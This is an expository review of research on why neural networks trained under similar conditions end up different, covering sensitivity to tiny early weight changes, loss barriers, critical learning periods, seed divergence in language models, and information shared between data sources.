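To test the theorem in the idealised world, Shi and colleagues computed the best solutions for both objectives from samples of different sizes, then checked whether the two networks ranked all the distances among eight chosen images in the same order. None of 96 pairs did with up to 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 did with about 17 billion, close to the number they had predicted. With the largest samples, the distances still differed by the predicted amount, but the difference almost vanished once they corrected for the formula above.

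Shi and colleagues trained image networks with each of the two objectives on 500,000 pictures and compared 64 pairs of networks. The theorem implies that the networks in each pair should agree at least on neighbours, but all 64 pairs failed that test. The best-fitting stretch of the distances removed only about 15% of the mismatch left by a linear rescaling. In a control that applied the theorem's formula exactly, the stretch removed all of that mismatch. This matches their earlier result for pretrained vision and language models, where stretching explained almost nothing.

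The theorem assumes that networks reach the best solution for their data and that images have a single table of true similarities. Trained networks have limited data, an architecture that favours some solutions, and no guarantee of reaching the best one. The failed prediction does not show which of these matters most. It does mean that these networks differ in which images they treat as similar, and that stretching alone cannot explain most of their disagreement.

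## Can a tiny change at the start of training produce a different network?

Two networks can differ even if they share their objective, design, data and starting weights. In experiments on image classifiers, researchers changed one weight very slightly before the first training step and kept everything else identical. The two resulting networks disagreed on about one in ten test images. A change made a little later in training has much less effect, at least on whether the two networks settle in the same region of weight space.

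### Copies trained on different data orders

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and its own random crops and flips of the pictures. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. If the error stays flat across all the mixtures, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region of weight space, called a basin. They counted a rise of less than two percentage points as flat.

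When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before the first training step, all but the smallest network failed the test, and their mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies made a little later passed. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, passed when it was copied 3% of the way through training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. ResNet-50 on ImageNet had to be copied 20% of the way through. Later copies have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with a full training run after the copies were made, and the results were the same.

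*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that the barrier between such copies nearly vanished if they split after two or three epochs (passes through the training data). The paper described the period before that as chaotic. Copies that split later shared a basin but still disagreed on some test pictures, and the later they split, the less they disagreed.

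In both studies, the copies received different examples at every step until the end of training. The final gap between them could come from this constant supply of new differences, or from training that magnifies whatever difference already exists. Suppose the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction and the copies are $\delta_t$ apart in that direction. One training step with step size $\eta$ changes the gap to roughly

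$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_t - \eta\,n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the difference between the gradients that the two batches contribute. If the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is 0.9, an initial gap shrinks to less than 0.003% of its size in 100 steps, but the noise $n_t$ still keeps the copies apart. If the curvature is negative and the factor is 1.1, the initial gap grows almost 14,000-fold without any noise at all. An experiment that changes the data order mixes the two effects. It also cannot test a disturbance smaller than ordinary training noise.

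### One change, then identical training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Start from random weights, or from the weights of a network that has already learned another task.
2. Train for $t$ steps.
3. Copy the network and add one small change to the weights of one copy.
4. Finish training both copies with the same examples in the same order, the same crops and flips, and software settings that make every calculation repeatable.
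5. Compare the two finished networks.

When they skipped the change in step 3, the two trained networks were identical, so any difference at the end must have come from that change.

They used two kinds of change: the gradient from a freshly drawn batch, which amounts to an extra training step of adjustable size, and random noise with no preferred direction. They measured each change relative to the size of the network's weights at initialisation, so a change of 0.01 is 1% as large as the starting weights taken together.

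Their main measure was the loss barrier. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the two finished networks and $\ell$ is the loss on the training data, the barrier is

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.12 and 0.14, and the loss peaks at 1.93 halfway between them. The average of the two networks' losses is 0.13, so the barrier is 1.80. A barrier near zero means the networks share a basin. In practice, Kwok and colleagues checked eleven evenly spaced values of $\alpha$.

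For representations they used angular CKA, which turns the usual score into an angle:

$$d = \arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$$

It ranges from 0, when CKA is 1, to $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), when CKA is 0. They measured it on 1,000 inputs at the output of the last block of layers. Their version leaves out the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which largely corrects for the effect of wide layers on chance scores.

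### The sensitive period is short

The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, to a test accuracy of about 89%. A change of 0.01% at initialisation produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes on this scale to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was still enough. A change that small is well below the random variation that hardware introduces when it repeats a calculation.

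The plots in *The Butterfly Effect* show loss barriers of up to roughly 4. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3, so some mixtures of two good networks do worse than guessing at random.

After 0.5% of training, or 125 steps, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. A smaller step size can't explain this, because the step size was still rising as part of warm-up, which lasted for the first 2% of the run. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% still produced a barrier. The direction of the change mattered little at initialisation, when random noise and gradient-like changes both led to high barriers. Later in training, random noise led to lower barriers than gradient-like changes did.

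Two other results don't fit the simple formula for the gap. The distance between the copies' weights did not grow exponentially, and when the change was made at the same point in training, the growth was almost the same whatever the size of the change. If every step multiplied the gap by a constant factor, the gap would grow exponentially, and a change a thousand times larger would leave the copies a thousand times further apart. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

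Work on much smaller models suggests two possible mechanisms. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of CIFAR-10. The properties of the final network varied smoothly with the step size up to a threshold, but erratically above it, where the boundaries between starting points that led to different outcomes were fractal. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) argues that even a two-layer model trained on eight examples can meet the conditions for "riddled" basins, in which starting points with different outcomes are so intermingled that no realistic precision would be enough to predict the result. It is unknown whether either mechanism operates in ResNet-20.

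A separate group, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), obtained similar results with almost the same design in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They made changes of size $10^{-7}$ to ResNet-20 and VGG-16, another image classifier. For VGG-16, large barriers appeared only if they made the change within about the first 2,500 steps. They place the turning point for ResNet-20 between steps 100 and 500.

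### As different as two random starts

The smallest change a computer can make to a weight is to flip its last binary digit. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained networks that differed at the start only in the last digit of one weight. They compared these with networks in which all the usual random choices differed, including the starting weights where these were random. The table gives the average share of test predictions on which two networks disagreed.

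| Network and data | One digit of one weight | All random choices |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small language model, news text | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Small classifier, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |

Completely new random choices made the networks barely more different than the one-digit change did, except on the easy digits. Two training runs with different seeds may therefore disagree mostly because training is unstable, rather than because their starting weights were far apart.

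The instability requires at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen flipped a digit in a linear classifier, no test prediction changed. A network can also depend on its starting weights without being sensitive to tiny changes in them. A two-layer linear network trained by gradient flow permanently retains a trace of its initial weights, but a tiny change to them has only a tiny lasting effect.

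They also trained copies identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the random choices differ. The finished copies still varied in accuracy nearly as much as if the choices had differed from the start. This seems to contradict the short sensitive period, but the experiment added new noise at every later step and measured the spread in accuracy rather than the barrier. Both results can be right, because Fort and colleagues had found that copies in one basin can still disagree. The early period seems to fix the basin, but not everything about the final network.

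### A language model that was most sensitive in mid-training

Language models may not follow the same timetable. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a small language model (77 million weights) at each of ten points in a 5,000-step run, made a relative change of $10^{-5}$ to one copy and trained both on the same text. Copies made at step 2,000 disagreed on the most likely next word in 35.7% of cases after only 200 further steps, and fewer than 1% of the longer passages they wrote were identical. Copies made at step 4,000 disagreed on the next word in only 1–1.5% of cases after 1,000 further steps.

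Ordinary evaluation would not have detected this. On 200 questions about everyday physics, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 answers but left accuracy at 56.0%, because as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The average loss also barely changed, since most of the switched predictions were near-ties.

The most sensitive point differed between three random seeds but always fell between steps 1,500 and 3,500, well after the start. Much of this may reflect the learning rate (the step size). Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.984 with how far apart the copies' next updates ended up, compared with 0.640 for Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score. They followed the copies for at most 2,000 steps and did not measure barriers, so their result doesn't show that the basin a copy would end up in could still change in mid-training.

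The experiment also helps distinguish noise from instability. Changing the order of the training text changed the loss on held-out text by nearly 0.5, while a one-off change to the model changed it by less than 0.06. So instability can alter a large share of individual predictions with little effect on overall quality.

The effect was much weaker in OLMo, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, when training continued from a published checkpoint. After 1,000 steps, the copies predicted a different next word 2.3% of the time on average.

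### How different are the representations?

For ResNet-20, the angles between the copies' representations range from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, or CKA scores of about 0.98 down to 0.83. Earlier and larger changes gave larger angles, and pairs with larger angles also had higher barriers. The failure to converge is fairly mild, because the two networks' last layers still arrange the pictures in broadly the same way, even though the networks have clearly different weights and make different mistakes.

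Other settings gave larger differences. With weight decay, the angles reached about 1.0 (a CKA of 0.54). This fits poorly with the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues, in which weight decay made independent runs more similar. The largest angles, close to 1.5, came from the language model BERT after further training on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A CKA below 0.1 is remarkably low for two copies of the same pre-trained model, although many different last-layer representations may work for a task with only two possible answers.

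Networks with no barrier between them still differ somewhat. The pairs of ResNet-20 copies that shared a basin had angles above zero, probably because two networks in one basin can treat individual pictures differently. Their weights can also be far apart. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had learned CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new task) on CIFAR-10. After an early change of 0.001%, the copies ended up 39.4 apart in weight space. After a change a thousand times larger, they ended up 40.4 apart, and the barrier was 0.00 in both cases. Such training is called "stable" because the copies reach the same basin, even if their weights end up far apart.

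### Are they the same network with the neurons reordered?

A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. Take a network with one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons (zero for negative inputs). In network P, the first neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. The output is exactly $x$. Network Q has the same two neurons in the opposite order. If the task is to copy an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the mixtures behave as follows:

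| Share of P in the mixture | Weights of neuron 1 (in, out) | Weights of neuron 2 (in, out) | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | $x$ | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | $0.25x$ | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | $x$ | 0 |

The barrier is 1, although P and Q are the same network in every respect that matters. Swapping the neurons of Q removes it.

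To check for this, Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for the reordering of one copy's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to the other's. This did not lower the barrier. They conclude that the copies probably differ in function and not just in the order of their neurons. In earlier work, the same algorithm lowered the barriers between networks from *different* random starts, at least to some degree. If neuron order were the main cause of the barriers here, the algorithm should have lowered them somewhat too.

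This is good evidence but not proof. The algorithm finds only an approximate solution, and it minimises the distance between the weights, not the barrier, so another reordering could still lower the barrier. The test is weaker for the Transformers in the study (BERT and the vision models), because the algorithm left all their neurons in place.

The angles provide a separate check, since CKA does not depend on the order of the neurons. The angle between P and Q is exactly 0, so reordering alone cannot produce an angle of 0.6. But some changes that leave the output intact do affect CKA, such as the stretch in one of the two copying networks described earlier. The most direct evidence is the disagreement on test pictures measured by Summers and Dinneen and by Zhou and colleagues, because rearranging a network's neurons cannot change its predictions.

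### Which training settings make a difference?

Kwok and colleagues varied the training of the CIFAR-10 classifiers one setting at a time, and in one case two together:

| Setting | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | More stable |
| A wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights | More stable, and the most effective single setting |
| Both of the above | More stable still, but a change at initialisation still led to barriers |
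| Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain SGD | Less stable, with barriers of up to about 20 |
| Batches of 512 pictures instead of 128 | Unclear |
| Weight decay | Unclear |

The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text and a conference poster by Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues report that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it. But the paper's appendix reports higher barriers with larger batches and slightly more stability with weight decay. Training also ranged from 10,000 to 25,000 steps across settings, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

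Kwok and colleagues suggest that wide networks are more stable because they train more like linear models. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because linear classifiers showed no instability.

Training that is less sensitive to small changes can also be slower or produce a worse network. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), networks reached 90% accuracy soonest at learning rates for which nearly every starting point was sensitive to small changes. Liu and colleagues reduced the disagreement between their language-model copies from 35.7% to 0.83% by damping the updates at sensitive times, but the loss on held-out text rose by 0.11. If fast learning and sensitivity go together, developers are unlikely to remove the sensitivity just to make their networks reproducible.

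### More pre-training can make fine-tuning less stable

Most networks in practical use begin from pre-trained weights, and pre-training largely took the ResNet-50 classifiers past the sensitive period for good. Copies fine-tuned from a fully pre-trained network had barriers close to zero after changes of up to 1%. Copies fine-tuned from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pre-training behaved more like networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning was also more stable when moving from 100 classes to ten than when moving from ten to 100.

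Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps into the pre-training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models, and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, QNLI and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the longest-trained checkpoint had the highest barriers. This instability was not a sign of a worse model, because the same checkpoint also reached the best accuracy after fine-tuning, for instance 91% on QNLI compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

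They also fine-tuned a version of OLMo with about a billion weights on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-training. Later checkpoints could again give higher barriers. The architecture or the amount of pre-training may matter more than the difference between language and vision. One vision Transformer had barriers about ten times as high with an extra round of training on ImageNet as without it.

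Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pre-training fits a network so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. As evidence, they note that the longest-trained MultiBERT checkpoint scored lower on QNLI before any fine-tuning than the earlier ones did (44% against 52% and 54%). But QNLI has two possible answers and all three scores are close to chance, so they are weak evidence about the models. The fine-tuning results are also averages of only two runs per setting. The finding that some heavily trained models are less stable seems fairly secure, but the explanation is still a guess.

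### Combining the copies

Instability is a problem for anyone who wants to merge networks by averaging their weights, because a barrier means that the average performs badly. But it can help an ensemble, which averages the *outputs* of several networks, because networks that make different mistakes can correct each other.

Summers and Dinneen found that an ensemble of two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose starting weights differed by a single bit was 1.82 percentage points more accurate than its members on average. Combining two classifiers with entirely different starting weights gave the same gain. Kwok and colleagues combined each original ResNet-20 with its changed copy, and the pair's accuracy rose from about 89% to about 90% as the angle between their representations increased.

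Deliberate changes would be most useful in fine-tuning, where all the copies start from the same pre-trained weights and tend to stay too similar. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned vision Transformers on CIFAR-100, pairs with larger angles between their representations did not make better ensembles. They suggest that averaging the outputs may do little more here than averaging the weights would. They leave open whether any kind of change reliably helps. A difference between representations helps an ensemble only if it leads the networks to make different mistakes, and a larger angle doesn't guarantee that.

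## Do early differences last, or does further training undo them?

Some early differences between networks last long after their cause is removed, while others shrink with further training. Image classifiers first trained on blurred pictures can remain less accurate even after many epochs of training on sharp ones. The predictions of language models trained with different random seeds first diverge and then, if the models are large enough, slowly become more similar again. These findings are compatible because they involve different disturbances and different measurements.

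### Blurred pictures at the start of training

Kittens can permanently lose sight in an eye that is covered early in life. Biologists call the time when such damage can occur a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in image classifiers. To imitate a cataract, they shrank the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which destroys fine detail. They trained each network on blurred pictures for some number of epochs and then on sharp ones for 160 more, the same number that an unimpaired network received.

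When the training pictures stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. In a second experiment, the pictures were blurred for 40 epochs at different points in training. The harm peaked at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and late blur did little or nothing. Sensitivity to blur lasted much longer than sensitivity to tiny changes in the weights, which had mostly ended in ResNet-20 after 125 steps, or about a third of an epoch. The two effects probably have different causes.

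Other disturbances did much less damage:

| Early disturbance | Lasting loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Large |
| Random noise in place of pictures | Smaller than for blur |
| Upside-down pictures | Almost none |
| Class labels swapped around | Almost none |

Upside-down pictures still contain edges and textures at every scale, so a network can keep most of what it has learned from them. The result for noise is more surprising, because noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing from noise, whereas it wrongly learns from blur that pictures have no fine structure.

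### Information in the weights

Their explanation relies on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. Its total over all the weights is

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\big[\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\rVert^2\big]$$

For each picture $x$, one draws a label $y$ from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the derivative of that label's log-probability with respect to each weight, and sums the squares. A high total means small changes to the weights would noticeably alter the predictions.

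In normal training, the total information rose quickly and then fell while accuracy was still slowly rising. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in much the same way. Most of the information was in the middle layers without blur, but after 100 epochs of blur most of it was in the higher layers, and it stayed there once the pictures were sharp. Networks that switched to sharp pictures earlier could partly shift the information back, and upside-down pictures did not affect its distribution. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms strong connections early and then loses the ability to reorganise them.

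The match between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fisher information also falls when a network becomes more confident. In a classifier with a single weight and two classes, an input $x$ contributes $x^2p(1-p)$ to the Fisher information, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This contribution falls from $0.25x^2$ at $p=0.5$ to about $0.01x^2$ at $p=0.99$. The shift between layers is harder to explain by confidence alone. It suggests that early blur leaves a lasting internal difference, although the study didn't compare the networks' representations directly.

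### How a head start becomes permanent

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect in a network simple enough to analyse. Two pathways, each a chain of linear layers, receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs together:

$$y = (\Omega_a + \Omega_b)\,x$$

Here $\Omega_a$ and $\Omega_b$ are the products of the weight matrices along each pathway. The task splits into independent features, and for each one the two contributions $k_a$ and $k_b$ must add up to a target strength $s$. In the simplest case, where the $D$ layers of a pathway start out equally strong, the equations reduce to

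$$\frac{dk_a}{dt} \;\propto\; D\,k_a^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-k_a-k_b)$$

and the same for $k_b$. The bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. When it reaches zero, both pathways stop learning, however unequal they are. The factor in front of it favours the pathway that is already stronger, and favours it more in deeper networks.

Suppose that $s=1$ and both contributions start at 0.01. We block pathway B until A has reached 0.04, then let both learn. They end up as follows:

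| Layers per pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With one layer, A stays 0.03 stronger than B. With two layers, A stays four times as strong as B. With four layers, the ratio of A to B grows, and A ends up with almost all of the total strength.

Such networks learn strong features before weak ones, so the timing of a block matters. In simulations with four layers per pathway, Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, pathway A learned every feature, including those learned after the block ended. When it began at epoch 400, it affected only the four features that the network had not yet learned, which A then learned. A block that began at epoch 750 made no difference.

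Pathway B could still learn. When one feature was permanently removed from pathway A, B learned exactly that feature once it was free to do so. It did not learn the others because A had left no error for it to correct. Weight decay would not restore the balance in deep pathways either, since one strong four-layer pathway needs smaller weights overall than two equal ones.

The network's output is the same however the pathways divide the computation, so this is another case of equal outputs with different internals. Whether CKA would detect the difference depends on which neurons one compares. In the two-layer version, pathway B's hidden layer is much weaker after a block. But across the hidden neurons of both pathways together, the table of similarities between inputs depends only on $k_a+k_b$, which is always $s$, so its CKA with an undisturbed network is 1. The division of computation between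 pathways can therefore differ permanently without the representations failing to converge.

Whether early differences last depends on the data as well as the network's depth. In a second task, the network had to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table. Kleinman and colleagues trained it first on a table built from ten independent patterns, then for 30,000 epochs on one built from five. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table left a three-layer network worse at the second. With 3,000 or more, the effect disappeared. Starting with a table built from only two patterns did no harm. Early training had a lasting effect only when there were too few later data to rule out the more complicated solution.

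### Resetting the learning rate

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of further training could repair the damage. But their main experiments lowered the learning rate by 3% every epoch, so after 60 epochs of blur it was down to 16% of its initial value. Even if training then continued forever, the remaining steps would add up to only about five epochs at the initial rate. They also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the decline cannot be the whole cause. However, that constant rate was a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so 160 epochs at it amount to little more than three at the usual rate.

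In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and confirmed the loss of accuracy. He then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended, which restored almost all the lost accuracy. Resetting to a higher learning rate improved the recovery. Early training on just 1,000 sharp pictures did more harm than heavily corrupting every picture, but a reset removed that harm completely. Resetting worked less well when only some classes had received corrupted pictures, because the network kept confusing those classes with the others.

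Pawlak also tested 17 kinds of corruption at moderate strength. Changes in brightness and colour saturation had no lasting effect, fog and mild blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and pixelation and "glass" distortion lowered it by more. Of the three kinds he tested at different strengths, Gaussian noise was the most harmful at moderate strength and the least harmful at extreme strength. This fits the earlier result for pure noise, since a network can't learn anything misleading from images whose content has been completely destroyed.

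Early blur may even be useful. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) trained networks with strong blur for 13 epochs, with weaker blur for 27 and then on mostly sharp pictures for 160. This lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 8.3%, but also slightly lowered accuracy on clean ones. They argue that the critical-period account is incomplete. However, their method keeps about one picture in five blurred until the end of training, so the benefit may not come from the early blur alone.

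### Traces of a forgotten language

The clearest evidence about representations comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models with 109 million weights on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. They left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate, so a slowdown in learning cannot explain their results.

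A model whose training switched from German to French soon lost its ability to predict German text from speech. After 4,000 updates, it did no better than it would have with shuffled audio. Its final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French.

Plantinga and colleagues looked for traces inside the model by playing it 500 German recordings, tabulating how similar its representations of them were, and comparing this table with those of other models. In the lowest four of the 12 encoder layers, the model remained more similar to a German-only model than French-only models were. This extra similarity was about 8% of the difference in similarity between pairs of models trained on the same language and pairs trained on different languages, and it had stopped shrinking. The other eight layers had almost no trace.

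Most of this trace may not be specific to German. Models that had switched from English to French kept a trace of about 6%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap widely. The models differed more clearly when trained on German, where the former German model reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than a French-only model and 13% fewer than a former English one. Swapping its lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed much of this advantage. So the early difference lasted and had practical effects, but it was small, and in most respects the model had come to resemble those that had learned only French.

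The evidence from text is weaker. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, followed one language model trained on 100 million words through 67 types of grammar test. In 24 of them it preferred the ungrammatical sentences early on and still did at the end, and in nine it corrected an early mistake. But the researchers did not change the early training, so the model may have kept learning the same error from the same text, for instance because the ungrammatical sentences contained more common word pairs.

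Early training can also make networks more alike. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained language models on part of an artificial grammar, then on the full grammar. Across 30 seeds, these models' representations were more similar to one another, measured by CKA, than those of models trained on the full grammar from the start.

### Language models that part and meet again

When two language models differ only in their seeds, neither receives a worse education than the other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed such models through training. They used Pythia, an open family of language models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each. For a given context, they compared the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that two models assign to every possible next token $s$, using the Kullback–Leibler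 divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Averaged over pairs of models and over contexts from 4,662 tokens of text, it fell, rose and fell again:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Nearly the same probability for every token |
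| 16–256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that depend on the context, in ways that differ between seeds |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Increasingly accurate continuations |

Throughout all this, the models kept getting better at predicting text. An invented example with only two possible words, where "Paris" is correct, shows how models can improve and grow apart at once:

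| Stage | Probability of "Paris", model 1 | Model 2 | KL divergence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The larger models moved closer together faster in the last phase. The smallest hardly did so at all and finished about as far apart as they had started. The model's size was not the only thing that mattered. Predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" stayed fairly similar across seeds, while those of nouns, verbs and adjectives diverged more. On rare words, models ended up further apart than before training. (Untrained models agree only because they all spread their probabilities evenly, so this is less alarming than it sounds.)

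Fehlauer and colleagues point out that the last phase begins at about the time models form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They suggest that these heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate also stops rising and begins to fall at around step 2,000, and smaller updates alone could bring models closer together. The learning rate can't be the full explanation, because the three smallest model sizes share a learning rate and still differ in how much they converge.

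Models that assign similar probabilities can still choose different answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the additional seeds and, in *PolyPythias*, compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement beyond chance peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally likely options, 0.5 means that the models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak may only mean that all the models started with the same wrong answers.

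### Do their internals meet again too?

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares models' outputs, not their representations. To examine the representations more directly, van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read parts of speech, names and other linguistic information from the activations. The probes did about equally well for every seed, so the models contain similar information, though they may arrange it differently.

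In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads of finished models trained from different seeds, in sizes up to 124 million weights. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. The researchers matched each head in one model with the head in the same layer of another that had the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models generally, the middle layers were the least consistent.

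The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more consistent across seeds than the attention heads were, so different sets of heads may produce similar overall representations. The comparison is rough because CKA, used for the residual stream, and the similarity of attention patterns, used for the heads, are different scales. Weight decay made the heads of deeper models considerably more alike across seeds while barely reducing performance, but it had no major effect on the residual stream.

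Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the preceding token, across nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged at around step 1,000 in nearly every case, but their positions in the network varied considerably more than the timing did. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four seeds of a small model had the same large-scale internal organisation but differed in the details.

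There is good evidence that the predictions of the larger Pythia models diverge and then converge again during training. None of these studies measures whether their representations do the same, so that is only a plausible guess.

### What can "permanent" mean?

A difference that remains at the end of training may be permanent, or it may be shrinking too slowly to notice. The blurred-picture experiments ended after 160 epochs on sharp pictures, and the Pythia runs ended after 143,000 steps. A falling learning rate makes the two possibilities hard to tell apart, because it eventually stops any remaining difference from shrinking. Fehlauer and colleagues examined Pythia checkpoints only up to step 128,000. The smallest models had not reconverged by then under one learning-rate schedule, but this doesn't show that they never would.

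In the linear model, early differences can be permanent in a stricter sense, because once the two pathways together produce the right output, the error is zero and further training on the same task changes nothing. The damage from blur is not permanent in this sense, since a larger learning rate removes most of it. The speech models fall somewhere in between. The trace of early differences in them levelled off at a constant learning rate, which is good evidence that it would survive longer training of the same kind, though perhaps not training of a different kind.

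Evidence is mixed on whether network size affects how long early differences last. Larger Pythia models reconverged more, but early deficits did more harm in deeper image classifiers and deeper linear networks. There is clearer evidence that the kind of disturbance matters, because blurred images did lasting damage to a classifier and upside-down images did not damage the same classifier lastingly. Changing the seed is also a milder disturbance than blur in one respect, since all the models learn from the same kind of text throughout training.

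Early differences also seem more likely to last when the later data only loosely constrain the answer. Models trained from different seeds disagreed most on rare words, which have few training examples, and the effect of early training on the table-filling task vanished when more entries were known. The speech models fit this pattern too, because learning French put little pressure on them to lose low-level features that did no harm. This account is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by blurring the early pictures, resetting the learning rate afterwards and tracking the CKA between these networks and undisturbed ones, with the CKA between two undisturbed seeds as the reference.

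## How much must two data sources share for their representations to align?

Two networks can also differ because they learned from sources that contain different information. Researchers have not found a minimum overlap that alignment requires. In controlled experiments, the best alignment networks reach falls steadily as more of the information they need appears in only one source. Larger networks can compensate when two sources present the same information in different forms, but not when one source lacks it. The evidence for this is good in artificial data but weaker in real pictures, text and sound.

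### A photograph and a menu

Suppose you have a photograph of a restaurant meal and the dish's entry on the menu. You can tell from either one whether the dish is a soup or a salad. Researchers use the term redundancy for task-relevant information that both sources contain. You need the menu to find the price and the photograph to judge the size of the portion. Task-relevant information in only one source is called uniqueness. Synergy is task-relevant information that neither source gives alone. For example, you have to compare the photograph with the menu to find out whether the kitchen sent the right dish.

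A framework called partial information decomposition treats these as amounts that add up. If $Y$ is the answer and $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ measures how much the two sources together reveal about it, then

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

where $R$ is the redundancy, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to each source, and $S$ is the synergy. All four depend on the question. The same photograph and menu are redundant for the type of dish and not for the price.

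Heterogeneity is how differently two sources encode their content, whatever the question. It is fairly low between an English and a French menu but very high between a photograph and a menu, even where these convey the same fact.

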